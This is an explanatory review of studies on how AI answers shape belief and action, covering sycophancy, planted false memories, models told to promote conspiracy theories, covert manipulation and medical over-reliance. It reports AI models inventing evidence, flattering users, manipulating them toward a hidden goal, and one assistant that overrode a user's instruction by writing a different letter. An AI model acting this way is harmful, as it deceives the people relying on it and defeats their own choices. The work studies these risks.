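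The definition of offloading is loose. Under the theory, all three conditions are necessary, but Guingrich and colleagues also write that earlier stages may already qualify. They try to distinguish offloading from ordinary trust in another person's word by arguing that an AI system frames a claim in a way the user would not have reached independently, but a good pharmacist does that too. The conditions are more useful to an investigator as three questions to ask than as a pass-or-fail test.

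### The case for deferring

People who take the word of a usually reliable source are not being careless, because they would get very little done if they checked every timetable and every dose. Shaw and Nave themselves write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational".

Their figures support this objection more than the word "surrender" suggests. The chatbot in their first experiment was wrong about half the time, yet participants who could use it averaged about 51% across right and wrong advice, compared with 45.8% for people working alone. Suppose the chatbot is right on a share *p* of puzzles and people treat its answers as they did in the experiment. They would then average 71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*) percent, which exceeds 45.8% once *p* passes about 36%. If the chatbot were right 90% of the time, they would average 67%.

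Researchers put errors in an AI's answers on purpose because two kinds of user are hard to tell apart when the AI is reliable. One kind accepts an answer because they have judged it and it seems right, and the other accepts any answer the AI gives. Both follow good advice, but the first should reject much more bad advice than the second. Shaw and Nave's participants followed 92.7% of the right answers they consulted and 79.8% of the wrong ones, so they did discriminate, but not by much.

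Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their participants' behaviour cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was nearly always wrong. But the participants couldn't know that without feedback, and anyone whose past experience with chatbots was good had reason to expect the same again. Under the payment rule, answering pays off for anyone with a better than even chance of being right, and average confidence with the AI was 73.5. If that rating can be read as a probability, most of these people decided reasonably, but from a mistaken estimate of the AI's reliability. Shaw and Nave's feedback group is better evidence of excessive deference. Its members could see when the chatbot had misled them, and they still followed 57.7% of the wrong answers they consulted, although each person saw few errors because there were only seven puzzles.

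None of this shows how often people accept false answers in everyday use, where models are mostly right. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether advice that is usually correct reduces "I don't know" answers to the same degree. People might well rely more on a better model because its good record earns their trust, though there would be fewer occasions for harm.

Even perfectly rational deference fails when a source's errors depend on what the user already believes. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows this with probability theory, and the medicines case can illustrate the argument. Suppose the woman thinks the pair is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If it is safe, 80% of patients' accounts are reassuring, and if it is unsafe, only 20% are. She tells the chatbot that she thinks the pair is safe, and it picks an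 account as though she were right. The account has an 80% chance of being reassuring, which raises her belief in safety to 80%, and a 20% chance of being alarming, which lowers it to 20%. On average she ends up at 68%. Had she guessed "unsafe", she would have ended up at 32% on average. Neither result depends on whether the pair is actually safe. Across many people who guess in proportion to their beliefs, the increases and decreases cancel out, so the group learns nothing while its members, on average, grow surer of their first guess.

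Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers are even. After each guess, an AI model offered another sequence. If someone guessed "increases by two", 8-10-12 would fit both the guess and the real rule, so it would seem to confirm the mistake. Among participants who saw random even numbers, 29.5% found the rule. Among those who used GPT-5.1 with its normal behavior, 5.9% found it, which was no better than the 8.4% among those whose model was told to confirm each guess.

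In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated 100-round conversations between an ideal reasoner and a chatbot that always validated the opinion she had just expressed, inventing evidence where necessary. She started out 50% confident in a false belief, and in half of the simulations she became at least 99% confident in it. Limiting the chatbot to true facts made this less common but did not prevent it, because the chatbot could still choose which facts to mention. Warning the reasoner about sycophancy also helped only partly. Real people may get bored or ask a friend, so these rates are a poor guide to how often actual users would be misled. But the simulation shows that someone can reason flawlessly from what a chatbot provides and still be badly misled, so the output may be at fault even when the user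 behaved reasonably.

### Signs in a real exchange

The investigator in the medicines case has no control group and must rely on the transcript, the woman's devices and her own account.

| Possible explanation | Signs for it | Signs against it |
|---|---|---|
| A ready answer ended her doubt | She wrote that she had no idea, then acted within minutes; or the answer appeared unasked above her search results | She had decided to take both before she saw it |
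| She stopped reasoning | The reply contradicted itself or the leaflet in her hand, and she raised no objection | She questioned the explanation, or opened the source and read it |
| Detail and tone convinced her | The reply stated figures and citations without hedging, and she repeats them as her reasons | She remembers no figure or source, only the conclusion |
| Agreement convinced her | She gave her own view first, and reruns with the opposite view produce the opposite answer | The answer stays the same whatever view she gives |
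| She offloaded the belief | Weeks later she still applies it, including to other medicines | She dropped it as soon as someone questioned it |

If a woman read the reply and closed the app, the transcript doesn't show whether she accepted it without checking or spent ten minutes on the phone to a pharmacy, so call records and browser history can matter more than the chat. Her own explanation may also be unreliable. Cheng and colleagues' participants praised the objectivity of models that were flattering them, and Wu and colleagues' participants thought emphatic answers had influenced them about as much as neutral ones, although only the neutral ones reliably changed their minds. It helps to ask her what she believed beforehand, and what she thinks the reply said, before showing her the transcript.

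Because the reply was wrong, accepting it was over-reliance by definition. Whether it was also unreasonable depends on the evidence she had. If she had asked the same chatbot forty questions about medicines, checked the first ten answers and found them all correct, she had good grounds for trusting the next one. Her grounds were much weaker if she had read a warning on the packet about that combination.

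## Measuring how far a belief moved

Suppose the woman in the medicines case says she is now 90% sure that the two medicines are safe together. We can't tell from that figure how much the chatbot contributed, because she may have been 85% sure before she asked. Nobody recorded her earlier belief, and nobody can observe what she would believe now if she hadn't asked, so researchers study groups instead. They ask everyone to rate a claim, often from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), then randomly assign people to different exchanges. They ask for the same rating again afterwards and, ideally, some weeks later.

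### Why a before-and-after difference can mislead

Ratings change for reasons unconnected with the output. A person's first rating depends partly on chance, such as a careless movement of the slider, so people chosen for their high ratings tend to give slightly lower ones the second time, an effect called regression to the mean. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) checked for this in *Just the Facts* among people who rated a conspiracy theory at 50 or above. Belief in the theory fell by 14.6 points among people whose AI argued against it, and by 1.4 points among people who chatted with an AI about an unrelated subject, such as cats and dogs. The argument therefore accounts for about 13 of the 14.6 points.

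When there are two answers, people who are unsure may also switch by chance. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants answer reasoning questions and then discuss some of them with a model. In the last conversation of their first experiment, the model always argued for the answer opposite to the participant's, and 79% of participants adopted it. But the researchers had picked questions on which people's average confidence was 21%. They put the probability of a chance switch at (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the person's confidence from 0 to 1, so about 40% would be expected to switch by chance.

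A comparison group is useful only if its members resemble the people they are compared with. People who ask a chatbot about two medicines are probably less sure of the answer than people who never ask, so comparing them would mix the effect of the reply with an existing difference. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, but they can become different if more people drop out of one group. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, 5.1% of participants left during the full dialogue, compared with 0.8% of those who got a single message. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis, counting every dropout's belief as unchanged, and the dialogue still lowered belief by 12.5 points more than the unrelated chat did.

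The right comparison group also depends on the question. Comparing people who read the false reply about the medicines with people who had an unrelated chat would measure the reply's whole effect. Comparing the first group with people who read a correct reply would show how much difference the falsehood made. If the woman would otherwise have read the leaflet, the best comparison is with people who read it.

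We can then use group results to estimate the chance that the reply made the difference for one person. Suppose 60% of people who read the false reply end up at least 80% sure that the pair is safe, compared with 15% of people who read the leaflet. If the reply never makes anyone less sure than the leaflet would, 15 of every 60 convinced readers would have been convinced even if they had read the leaflet instead, and the reply made the difference for the other 45. For a convinced reader about whom we know nothing else, that chance is 75%.

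### False memories

People's memories also change over time, even without an AI system. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a short silent video of an armed robbery at a shop. A control group went straight to questions about what they remembered. The others first answered 25 questions, five of them misleading, on a form, from a scripted chatbot or from a language-model chatbot. One misleading question asked about a security camera where the robbers had "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot. The researchers instructed the language model to agree with every answer, so if someone confirmed this detail, it praised them and elaborated on the non-existent car.

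| Group | False memories straight afterwards | False memories one week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Language model that agreed | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The percentages are shares of the five false details, not of people. The scripted chatbot asked the same questions without reacting to the answers, so the model's agreement and elaboration added about 10 points.

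The gap between the two groups shrank from about 26 points to 16 in a week, because false memories nearly doubled in the control group, which had not been asked misleading questions. The bottom row alone does not show that the effect faded.

A chatbot can distort people's memory of a text too. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, had 180 people read an article and then either do nothing more, read an honest or misleading summary, or discuss the article with an honest or misleading chatbot. The misleading summary produced false memories, and the misleading chatbot produced significantly more. According to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, the misleading versions also made people less confident in what they remembered correctly, an effect that Chan and colleagues did not find.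 PsyPost notes that participants read only one article, which had no particular relevance to their lives, and that the researchers tested their memory immediately.

An interviewer who asks the woman about her exchange with the chatbot can repeat the mistake in the form. The question "When it told you they were safe, did it mention the dose?" assumes that the chatbot told her they were safe, which is the point in dispute.

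### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct measurements of how far an AI system can push people towards a false belief. The researchers ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it, and only those who gave a rating between 25 and 75 could continue. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to chat with a model instructed to argue either for the theory or against it. Participants typically sent four or five messages, and the median conversation lasted between five and ten minutes. An automated fact-checker rated 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

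The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. The second used the standard GPT-4o, and the third added an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth used four newer models with their normal safeguards. In every experiment except the third, the instructions allowed the models to invent evidence.

| Model | Shift when it argued for the theory | Shift when it argued against | False claims when it argued for the theory |
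|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | +4.55 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

In the first two experiments, the upward and downward shifts did not differ significantly in size. GPT-4o's normal safeguards made almost no difference, since the standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations when told to.

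These experiments had no control group that chatted about something else, because earlier studies had found almost no change in such groups. That is a reasonable basis for judging the size of each shift, but a weaker one for comparing the two. If belief drifted down by 1.4 points whatever the AI argued, as it did among the conspiracy believers in *Just the Facts*, the true effects in the first experiment would be 15.0 points up and 10.7 down, a gap of 4.3 points instead of 1.5. The drift was probably smaller here, because participants started near the middle of the scale.

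Participants also rated the AI more highly when it misled them. In the first experiment, those whose AI promoted the theory rated its arguments higher than those whose AI argued against it (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84). They also said it gave them more new information, and found it less adversarial and no more biased. Their trust in generative AI rose by 0.52 on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37 in the other group. Participants gave these ratings before learning that the AI might have lied, but outside an experiment a misled user may never learn that.

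The truth instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote the theory, it did not. It often argued against the theory as it set out the facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points on average. In the remaining conversations, it promoted the theory but raised belief by nearly 8 points, only 64% of the standard model's effect. The instruction did not measurably weaken the arguments against conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues had not registered this third experiment separately and describe its results as exploratory.

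Even in the quarter of conversations where the model's claims were most accurate, belief rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the first three experiments. A model can still mislead by selecting and omitting facts, and checking claims one by one does not reveal this.

GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, promoted the theory as instructed in only 21% of conversations, compared with 88% to 97% for the other three models. It openly refused in 16% and argued against the theory in the remaining 62.5%. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, and belief fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to convince. Its behaviour shows that a capable model need not follow an instruction to mislead. These rates apply to particular versions, and later releases from any of the four companies might behave differently.

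After the final ratings, everyone whose AI had promoted a theory read that the AI might have used false information, then chatted with a second model that rebutted the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second, it lowered belief by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below its starting level. The correction came within minutes and combined a disclosure with a detailed rebuttal, so these results do not show how well a rebuttal would work alone or a month later.

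### Why the average shift is not enough

The average shift of 13.6 points in the first experiment could have come from everyone moving a little or from a few people moving a long way. Costello and colleagues also report that 7% of people moved at least 40 points in the direction the AI argued when it promoted the theory, and 16% did when it argued against it. In two groups of 1,000, that would be about 70 and 160 people, so large shifts were more common when the AI argued against the theory.

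| Per 1,000 people | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| People who moved 40 points or more | 70 | 160 |
| Least these people can have contributed to the total | 21% | 53% |
| Highest possible average shift among everyone else | 11.6 points | 6.8 points |

The 70 people who moved furthest towards the theory account for at least 70 × 40 = 2,800 of the group's 13,600 points. That leaves the other 930 people with at most 10,800 points, an average of 11.6 each. Promoting a theory therefore tended to make many people somewhat more inclined to believe it, while arguing against it affected fewer people, who abandoned it more completely.

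Average shifts and large shifts carry different risks. Someone who starts at 55 and moves by the average amount ends at about 69, and a person who is 69% sure that two medicines are safe together still has reason to check. But if millions of people shifted that much on whether a vaccine works or an election was fair, the total effect could be large. Someone who moves from 55 to 95 is nearly certain and has little reason to look further. One participant in the second experiment, who wondered whether the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, went from 49 to 99 in a single conversation, then down to 10 after the correction. The 7% matters more than the average when a belief could lead one person to do something drastic.

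The scale may partly explain the difference between 7% and 16%. Only people who start at 60 or below can rise by 40 points, and only those who start at 40 or above can fall by 40. The average starting point was 55, so people had, on average, somewhat more room to fall than to rise.

People also differed in how easily their beliefs moved. Costello and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the gap between the beliefs people would hold after hearing each side. The estimated gap was 17.5 points in the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most movable. Beliefs moved further in either direction among people with more trust in AI, and less among frequent users of AI. Political views, age and religiosity made no reliable difference.

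### Facts and the appearance of facts

Several features of these conversations could explain the shifts, including the AI's politeness, its apparent neutrality, the length of its replies and the evidence it offers. *Just the Facts* tested them by removing one feature at a time, in two experiments with 2,193 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. The AI always argued against the theory.

In the first experiment, the standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points. The effect was about as large when the researchers revealed the AI's aim in advance, presented the exchange as a debate, told the model to inform rather than persuade, or roughly halved the length of its replies. The effect was clearly weaker only when the model had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. It then used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, and belief fell by 3.8 points. In the second experiment,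 a single tailored message had an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect.

The first experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about six or seven points, so some of the other features may have contributed a little. The instruction to avoid evidence removed specific facts, citations and precision together, so the result does not show which of them matters most.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found a similar pattern in politics. They ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. They measured the effect as the difference in agreement, on a percentage scale, between people a model had tried to persuade and a control group that had no such conversation. They varied the models, the training and the instructions, and used automated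 tools, validated against professional fact-checkers, to count and check 466,769 claims.

Telling a model to supply facts and evidence was the most effective of the eight strategies tested, moving opinion by 10.6 points. Telling it simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

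This may be consistent with *Just the Facts*, even though shorter replies with about a third fewer claims worked as well as long ones there. The short conversations had only 8.5 fewer claims. At 0.3 points per claim, that would reduce the effect by about 2.6 points, which is too little for that experiment to detect.

The most persuasive conditions were also less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, with 29.7% of claims inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. These conversations also had far more claims, 22.1 compared with an average of 5.6. That works out at about 6.6 inaccurate and 15.5 accurate claims per conversation, compared with 0.9 and 4.7. Since both numbers rose, the extra persuasion could have come from either. When the researchers accounted for the total number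 of claims, they found no sign that inaccurate ones added to the persuasion.

They also tested the point directly by telling one model to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. Inaccuracy therefore looks more like a by-product of pressing a model for as many facts as possible than the reason people change their minds. The rise was small, though, and a model that made far more false claims might have given a different result.

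The truth instruction in the conspiracy experiments is evidence on the other side. It barely changed the number of checkable claims (12.0 per conversation, compared with 12.6 without it), but it made the case for the theories much weaker, even when the model complied. The subject matter may explain the difference. On a political question such as tax or housing, a model can usually find plenty of accurate facts for either side, so inventing more adds little. A false conspiracy theory has fewer accurate facts in its favour, so a model that is not allowed to invent any has less to argue with. If so, permission to lie matters most for claims with little real evidence.

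### Whether truth has an advantage

The average shifts in the first two conspiracy experiments give no sign that people could sense when an argument was false. If they could, a true claim would have persuaded more of them than a false one that the AI argued equally hard. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, report that the AI's false claims were more persuasive than its true ones. In their experiment, 589 people rated true and false news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict, and could then revise their ratings. Some saw only a label, such as "This is false", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3.

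Wrong labels alone misled people, and adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. Explanations were less effective at making people believe false headlines when the reasons given did not logically support the verdict. But people who did better on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer were misled no less, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were more likely to believe a false headline that came with a deceptive explanation.

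Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false. That comparison is less convincing than it sounds, because they measured the size of the change, and a wrong explanation has more room to change a rating. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but can move down by three after a deceptive one. The analysis was also not in their registered plan. The effect of adding an explanation to a wrong label is better evidence, because both groups saw equally wrong verdicts.

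Jones and colleagues give the best account of when truth helps a model persuade. In four experiments, they used questions with definite answers so that they could assign a model to argue for a right or wrong answer. They pooled the conversations in which the truth of the model's answer did not depend on how accurate the model had been earlier. When the model disagreed with the participant, it persuaded them 81% of the time if its answer was true and 71% if it was false.

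Nearly all of that advantage came from people who were confident to begin with. The estimated advantage was about one percentage point among participants who were 50% confident in their first answer and 17 points among those who were 90% confident. Confident participants were harder to talk out of a right answer, but only slightly harder to correct when they were wrong. The pooled analysis was exploratory. Removing the few conversations in which the model gave up its position brought the overall advantage just below statistical significance, though the link with confidence remained.

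The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human persuaders. People succeeded 65% of the time when they argued for a true answer and 33% when they argued for a false one. GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time for true answers and 63% for false ones. GPT-5's smaller gap suggests that it is better than an ordinary person at making a wrong answer sound right, but the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant.

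This account also fits the conspiracy experiments, which admitted only people who were unsure. Jones and colleagues found almost no advantage for truth among such people. Truth probably does have an advantage, then, but it depends on what the listener already knows. That advantage would probably have given little protection to the woman in the medicines case, who had nothing to test the reply against.

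### From experiments to ordinary use

All these participants were volunteers, and most did the studies for pay or course credit. Hackenburg and colleagues told people they could stop after two turns, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes, which suggests interest. Still, the researchers doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political discussions outside a survey. A woman who wants to know about her own medicines is likely to pay closer attention than a paid participant, which might make her more careful or easier to persuade.

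In most of the experiments, researchers also instructed the models to persuade or mislead, so the results are closer to what a company could achieve by steering a model than to the effect of an ordinary mistake. But the instruction to persuade may matter less than one would expect. In *Just the Facts*, a model told only to inform people lowered belief by 11.6 points, about as much as one told to persuade them. The model's facts were meant to correct a false belief, but people who can't check a confident, detailed answer may respond the same way to invented facts.

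The duration of a falsehood's effect is harder to study, because researchers who give people a false belief have a duty to correct it. Costello and colleagues corrected participants' false beliefs within minutes, so they could not learn how long those beliefs would have lasted. The longest follow-up of deliberately misleading output described here is one week, in the robbery experiment. Studies of other kinds of persuasion followed people for longer, with mixed results. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. In an earlier study that *Just the Facts* cites, arguments against conspiracy theories kept essentially their full effect for two months.

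Most of these experiments also measured a single conversation, while many people use the same assistant every day. Jones and colleagues gave participants five conversations in a row with the same model. In the third experiment, some participants had a model that argued for the wrong answer every time. In the last conversation, it challenged the correct answer they had been most confident in. The model talked 21% of participants out of that answer if they had learned the right answer after each earlier conversation, and 48% if they had not. A model that had been right in all four earlier conversations did no better than this, persuading 38%. People who ask a chatbot about medicines rarely get that kind of feedback, so its past mistakes may do nothing to weaken its influence on them.

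## Tracing the belief to an action and a harm

The woman in the medicines case could be 90% sure that the two medicines are safe together and not take them, because her back gets better before she reaches the chemist. She could also doubt the reply and take both anyway, because the pain is bad enough. A change in belief is therefore weak evidence of a change in behaviour, so researchers have to measure behaviour separately.

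Researchers can ask people what they intend to do, which is easy, but people often fail to carry out their intentions. They can offer people a small commitment, such as a petition or a donation, which involves a real choice but puts little at stake. They can also ask people weeks later what they did. The answers cover ordinary life but depend on memory and honesty. Watching what people do would give the best evidence, but researchers can't ethically mislead patients about their tablets and wait to see who falls ill, so experiments stop well short of serious injury.

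### Actions that do not follow beliefs

A conversation with an AI system can change what people do. In the first of two experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), people who had a persuasive conversation about a real petition were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign it than the control group. Their attitudes also changed, but the effects on attitudes did not predict the effects on signing. How much people learned was closely linked to changes in attitude but hardly at all to signing. The conversation that changes people's opinions most may therefore not be the one that gets the most people to act.

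In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 competed with canvassers from a British fundraising firm to get people to donate real money to charity, using information about what a donation achieves. Its advantage over human persuaders extended to donations. Neither study set out to test false output, so they show that an AI system can move people to act, but not that a falsehood caused the action.

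An AI system can also change an action without changing the belief behind it. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) studied assistants that use what they know about a user to override a new instruction. In an experiment with 360 participants, one version of the assistant wrote a suspension letter instead of the cancellation letter the user wanted. Among people who got this version, 75.0% sent the letter, including 11 who still said at the end that they wanted to cancel. When the assistant openly resisted instead, fewer people finished the task, but the letters they sent matched their instructions. Asking the user what she believed would miss the problem in a case like this, so the investigator has to compare the document she sent with the one she asked for.

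### Manipulation in three domains and three countries

Akbulut and colleagues measured belief and behaviour in the same people in nine studies, with 3,590 participants in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. Each country had one study on public policy, one on finance and one on health.

Participants first gave a rating from 0 to 100, such as how strongly they supported a policy. About a third then read static cards that favoured one side. The rest chatted for at least five turns with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of persuading them to take one side. Under explicit steering, the model was instructed to use specific manipulative cues. Under non-explicit steering, it was given the goal but instructed not to invent information or deceive anyone.

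After a final rating, participants could make two commitments. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus ($3 in the US) to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, then could ask to see a financial adviser and stake a real bonus of up to $1 on their plan. In the health studies, they chose between two food supplements, then could ask to see a health adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial pack. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, as participants learned at the end.

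The results below combine the three countries. Odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who did not. The odds ratio in brackets compares the AI group's odds with the card group's, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. An asterisk marks a difference from the card group that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
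|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: view strengthened | 47% | 55% (1.39)* | 56% (1.46)* |
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% (1.83)* | 49% (2.10)* |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% (1.25)* | 40% (1.34)* |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% (1.25) | 15% (1.25) |
| Finance: preference strengthened | 17% | 42% (3.53)* | 49% (4.76)* |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% (3.05)* | 65% (3.44)* |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% (1.16) | 20% (1.20) |
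| Finance: staked money | 52% | 60% (1.38)* | 62% (1.52)* |
| Health: preference strengthened | 58% | 50% (0.73)* | 59% (1.04) |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42)* |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% (1.05) | 21% (1.07) |
| Health: paid for a trial pack | 10% | 10% (1.02) | 11% (1.16) |

Only two of the six behaviours, petition signing and staking money, changed significantly, and both changed less than the beliefs in the same domain. In the finance studies, explicit steering nearly tripled the share of people whose preference grew stronger, but the share who staked money rose by only about a fifth (an odds ratio of 1.52, which is easily misread as a 52% rise). In the health studies, explicit steering changed which supplement people preferred without measurably changing how many paid for one.

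The petition result also overlaps with the change in belief. Each person was free to sign only a petition that matched their final view, and the measure counted signatures for the side that the AI or the cards had favoured. Someone the AI persuaded could therefore add to the count without becoming more willing to sign petitions.

The cards were themselves a form of persuasion, so the odds ratios show how much more effective a conversation was than one-sided text. This matters most for the health studies, where the cards took the form of reviews from a focus group and changed beliefs more than in the other domains. Participants in the health studies also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safeguards on health topics may have made the conversations less engaging. The weak results in health could come from persuasive cards, a cautious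 model or wary participants, so they are poor evidence that people resist bad medical advice.

Results also differed by country, mainly between India and the other two. Indian participants were more likely to make both kinds of commitment in the policy and health studies, although fewer of them strengthened their views. A British or American study of belief would have been a poor guide to the Indian participants' behaviour.

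Akbulut and colleagues also counted eight manipulative cues in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency and attacks on an out-group. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of the model's responses under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering, but none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two groups. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief and behaviour, while attacks on an out-group and attempts to sow doubt about other sources were associated with more change in belief. These are only correlations, and they were not corrected for the number of tests. A model may also produce appeals to fear because someone is already resisting.

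The counts are uncertain because a language model made them, and its accuracy was 95% on clear examples but only 57% on a set of difficult ones. Even so, a transcript full of threats and guilt trips is evidence of an attempt to manipulate, but it doesn't show that the attempt worked. A conversation may also have changed someone's mind without any of these tactics.

### What people would post about a conspiracy theory

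People who hold a false belief can spread it by repeating it. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues asked 1,272 participants to write a social media post about their chosen conspiracy theory before and after the conversation, and to rate from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to share it. For ethical reasons, nobody published the posts. The researchers counted a post as public support for the theory if it favoured the theory and its writer rated the chance of sharing it above 50.

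When the AI argued against the theory, the share of participants who would post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. Arguments for the theory had much less effect. The share who would post in favour rose by 8.8 points after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 and by 8.5 with Grok 4, but neither increase was quite statistically significant. Gemini 3 Pro produced no reliable change. GPT-5.2, which mostly refused to promote the theories, reduced the share by 20.8 points.

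Beliefs had moved by similar amounts in both directions with the three models that complied, so a difference in belief doesn't explain the difference in posting. The gap in posting remained among people whose private belief had not moved towards the AI's side. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are careful about spreading claims that may be false, partly because doing so could damage their reputation.

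These are intentions to share mock posts, although Costello and colleagues cite earlier evidence that such intentions are a reasonable guide to real sharing. The caution may also apply only to public posts. The woman in the medicines case told only her brother, in private, so she had much less reason to worry about looking foolish.

### Whether people carry out a chatbot's advice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice.

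In the control group, which the model advised about hobbies, 59.5% followed the advice. People were therefore 16 percentage points more likely to follow advice on personal problems than on hobbies. This gap doesn't measure how many people acted because of the advice, since the two groups received different suggestions and nobody knows what they would have done without them. Someone who already planned to see a doctor would count as following the chatbot's advice if it told her to see one.

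People were not noticeably more selective about following more serious advice. More than 60% of participants said they had followed advice that an automated rater classed as high-stakes, as did 62% of those with the most severe problems. The share who said they had followed advice rose slightly, from 73.6% to 77.7%, when the model had personal details about the user. Younger people, religious believers and experienced chatbot users were more likely to say they had followed the advice, although these are correlations.

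The advice was mostly harmless. The researchers filtered out the 0.09% of the model's messages that were potentially harmful, which would otherwise have reached 22 participants. The study therefore shows that people say they act on a chatbot's advice when it is generally sound, even when a lot depends on it. It does not show whether they would notice and reject a dangerous suggestion. Even with sound advice, people who had discussed their problems were no better off in well-being after two to three weeks than those who had discussed hobbies.

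### Wrong advice in medical decisions

The randomised trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, run in Pakistan in 2025, tested whether doctors would catch medical errors that the woman could not. The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

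Doctors with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points. The doctor's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered top-diagnosis accuracy by about 29 points in the cases where they appeared. Consulting the model was optional, and about 70% of the doctors did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

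The trial shows that wrong recommendations lead to worse diagnoses than right ones. It had no group without AI, so it does not show whether these doctors would have done better with no recommendations. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark for medical second opinions, describes an earlier study in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate. Visual explanations of the recommendations did not remove the effect.

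Citations can make the problem worse. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

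The most dangerous situation, in which the physician was right and the system was wrong, arose 48 times. When the physician thought that none of the sources supported the system's answer, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. The gap is wide, but the numbers are small. Chanda and colleagues also did not assign the sources at random, so a physician who already found the wrong answer plausible may have been more inclined to see support for it.

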